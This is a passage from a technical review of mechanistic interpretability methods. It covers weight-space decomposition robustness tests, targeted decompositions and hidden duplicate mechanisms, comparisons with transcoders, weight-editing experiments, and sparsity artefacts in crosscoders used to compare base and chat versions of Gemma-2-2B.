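Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect a decomposition to survive every search, and they don't think it should. A search can exploit the harmless noise that inactive circuits in superposition add to the output.

They prefer a practical standard that requires a decomposition to survive only the ablations researchers would realistically make. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, a researcher would switch off the parts that matter for biology and expect predictions on other text to stay the same. The chosen masks are unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input, and if they did, only the predictions on that input would get worse. A systematic fault, however, could spoil the edit on many inputs.

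This is a sensible aim, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify how many search steps a decomposition must survive or how much divergence would count as failure. Fixing the number of steps would not be enough to define the test, because step size also matters. Without a limit set in advance, researchers can blame any bad result on noise.

Noise and systematic faults should leave different traces, however. Suppose the unimportant parts only add small random disturbances that are independent from one text position to the next. A search that sets n masks for N positions can then raise the average squared disturbance, relative to random masks, by a factor of at most about

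3 × (1 + √(n/N))²

The 3 is there because random masks remove fractions of a part whose squares average 1/3, while the search can remove whole parts. With 38,912 masks and 65,536 positions, the factor is about 9. Random masks gave a divergence of 0.24 when applied to random subsets of the matrices, so noise of this kind could account for a divergence of about 2, or somewhat more if every matrix is masked. The divergence found by the search passes 2 between steps 40 and 80 and eventually reaches 40.

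The estimate is crude, because real interference is correlated between positions and later layers can amplify a disturbance. Still, it suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the results of the longest searches. Finding the worst masks on one set of texts and applying them to another would test this directly. The masks should lose most of their effect if it came from noise, and keep it if it came from a systematic fault.

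The requirement is meant to let researchers combine explanations of different inputs, so another check would be to switch on the parts that matter for one input together with those that matter for another, and see whether the model still produces the same output for each. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. They propose that future searches focus on combinations of parts that other texts in the same batch need, and they suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

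A decomposition can therefore fail the practical standard only if the researcher specifies beforehand which ablations to run, which data to use and how much damage is acceptable.

### Later runs and hidden duplicates

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the mechanisms that a network uses on chosen inputs and leave everything else in a remainder, Δ. On those inputs, a search looks for damaging changes to Δ and the unimportant subcomponents. On other text, Δ stays on.

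They applied this to the same four-layer model, using text in CSS, the web styling language. The resulting decomposition has 1,638 subcomponents, of which an average of 89.6 are active at a time, and took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The divergence under adversarial masks was 0.45, lower than for the full decomposition, though CSS is a much narrower task than general text. With only these subcomponents, the model still predicts CSS fairly well, diverging from the original by about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence is at least 2.

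Some subcomponents were more specific than expected. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing subcomponents like it makes the model's predictions worse on CSS while leaving its predictions on other languages largely unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested for a fault that the search can't detect. If a network does the same job in two places, as the two-node network described earlier does, a decomposition can mark one copy as important and ignore the other without changing the output.

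One test removes a subcomponent from the full network and, separately, from the circuit of important parts alone. If the removal has little effect on the full network but clearly damages the circuit, something outside the circuit was probably compensating. In a toy network trained to copy a token using either of two attention layers, the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts, and the test exposed them. The test also gave preliminary evidence of missing duplicates in the CSS decomposition.

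The test works only if the hidden copy compensates almost completely, so it covers a small fraction of subcomponents. Duplicates matter especially for editing, because erasing one copy of a fact could leave the other in place.

The data used for the decomposition also affect how many subcomponents it finds. For the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference partly to merging, since two subcomponents of one matrix that are always active together in the chosen data can become one. The targeted subcomponents may pass ablation tests on those prompts, but they are not simply a subset of those in the full decomposition.

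The published VPD runs on language models appear to come from its developers and people working with them, and Sharkey is an author of both papers. Outside critics have focused on the method's reliance on rarely used parts, because the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as those that would drive deliberate deception, might be active on much of the text. The developers reply that VPD did find a mechanism that runs almost everywhere, which moves information from each token to the next. They accept that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model uses them all at every position. Ablation tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because a part that contains all those circuits is always important and therefore always on.

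### Transcoders trained for the same goal

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring the rise in the model's loss. At equal sparsity, the loss rose less with VPD, whether they measured sparsity by the number of active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer, or parameters in the active parts.

The comparison gave VPD an advantage because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to match each layer separately. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear lead. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with roughly 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

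But the retrained transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. A transcoder's input can be either the original network's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations with errors. Those trained on activations with errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original activations. VPD's result hardly changed between the two conditions, or when only one layer was replaced at a time.

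A faithful replacement for a layer should work in all these conditions, so the transcoders had probably learned to compensate for one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's somewhat higher loss to its faithfulness. But VPD also had an advantage in this test, because its training masks random parts of random matrices, which exposes it to similar conditions. A fairer comparison would use a transcoder trained on a mixture of all the conditions.

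### Edits as predictions

An edit tests more than an ablation does if the researcher predicts the edit's effect from what the parts are supposed to do. VPD's training rewards a correct output when unimportant parts are shrunk or removed, but not a sensible result when someone rewrites an important part.

#### Changing what a subcomponent writes

Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the opening character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked and had limited effects on other text.

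LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights, did better than the hand edit when trained on 947 examples, both near the emoticons and in the rest of the text. With only 10 examples, LoRA did less damage than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They measured success only at positions where the edited subcomponent was already important, so the result doesn't show how many emoticons the subcomponent misses. They also discarded the original writing direction, so the experiment tests what the subcomponent reads but not what it normally writes.

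Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model on the same numpy and pandas prompts, which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to numpy and one to pandas, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. As predicted, the edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code. Predictions on most other text barely changed, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

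They report that these were the only two pairs they tried, so they didn't select a success from many attempts. As a control for the related experiment of erasing the completions, they also trained a decomposition on the two prompts alone. It reproduced the model's answers on those prompts, but removing its parts badly damaged the model's performance on other text. Ablation on other text therefore distinguished the two decompositions, which reconstruction on the prompts couldn't do.

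Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are an easy target. A fact that the model can express in many ways would be a harder test.

#### Removing German by changing one number

One of VPD's developers later used the same decomposition of the four-layer model to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. The developer fine-tuned only the strengths of 16 subcomponents, and eventually of just one, whereas fine-tuning usually adjusts many weights.

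With 16 subcomponents, the edit also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. Most of the subcomponents' labels referred to foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone. The developer predicted that changing only that subcomponent would do less harm to the other languages, and it did. Performance on German fell to the level of uniform guessing, while performance on French and Spanish barely changed.

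However, the ablation still made the model worse at Italian. A closer look showed that the subcomponent wasn't purely German, so its label was wrong. One of the experiment's two predictions therefore held, and the failure of the other led to a corrected description of the subcomponent.

The single number needed about 4 tokens of German for this result, while LoRA needed about 32. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the decomposition and its labels had already used German text. The LoRA was also trained to preserve only English, with no penalty for damaging French. But a LoRA restricted to the same weight matrix still badly damaged the other languages, so choosing the right matrix wasn't enough to protect them.

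In the best setting, fine-tuning also went beyond ablation by making the subcomponent's strength negative, outside the 0 to 1 range that VPD uses in training. The study did not compare the result with SAEs. A steering vector built from SAE latents might have done as well, although it would change the activations instead of the weights.

### Latents that seemed unique to chat models

The sparsity penalty can also make a decomposition show false differences between networks. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that describes the activations of two models at once. Each latent j has a single activation f_j shared by both models, but a separate direction in each. If its direction in one model has length zero, the latent seems to represent something that only the other model has.

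Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, which has had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. Their ordinary crosscoder found 3,176 latents that appeared only in the chat model. These would be natural candidates for what chat training had added, but most turned out to be artefacts of the penalty

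λ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where d_j,base and d_j,chat are the latent's two directions.

One artefact is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has length a in the base model, and the latent represents it there with length b. For a fixed amount f, the terms in the loss that depend on b are

f²(a − b)² + λfb

The minimum is at b = a − λ/(2f), or at 0 if a is smaller than λ/(2f). A concept that is weak but present in the base model can therefore lose its base direction entirely.

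The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different latents in the two models. One shared latent with activation f adds f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖ to the sparsity penalty. Splitting it into two latents with the same activation, one for each model, adds the same total, so the penalty does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

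#### Checking against the real activations

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a latent's direction in the chat model and ask how much of it the base model's activations contain. They find the scale β that minimises

Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

where h_base(x_i) is the base model's activation on input x_i. They calculate the same scale for the chat model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.

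They then calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for the error, the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct. If the concept appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents must be representing it, which indicates decoupling. They counted a latent as chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. On 50 million tokens, most of the 3,176 latents failed this check.

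A crosscoder with BatchTopK did much better, with most of its apparently chat-only latents passing. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so two separate latents take up two places instead of the one a shared latent would use. It also has no penalty that shrinks a weak direction to zero.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output diverged from the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by how exclusive their direction lengths suggested they were. At the start of a response, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the ordinary crosscoder, the same ranking didn't identify the influential latents, but the new check did.

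The latents still capture only part of what chat training changed. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as its latents did. A simple baseline, copying the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

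#### Forcing latents to be exclusive

Crosscoders are trained to reconstruct the two models being compared with the same latents, which favours shared features and can hide real differences. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some latents for each model and fixed their directions in the other model at zero.

On synthetic data with 2,048 planted concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, a crosscoder with latents reserved for individual models recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. It also generally produced more false positives. Some reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no planted concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference may be worse than investigating a false one.

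With reserved latents, a direction of length zero is no longer evidence of anything, because the researcher set it to zero. For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a check that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similarly the two models behaved.

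The effects of the reserved latents failed to transfer more often than those of the most exclusive-looking latents in an ordinary crosscoder. A successful transfer is good evidence that both models share a feature, but a failure is harder to interpret because the other model may have the feature in a form that the linear map doesn't capture.
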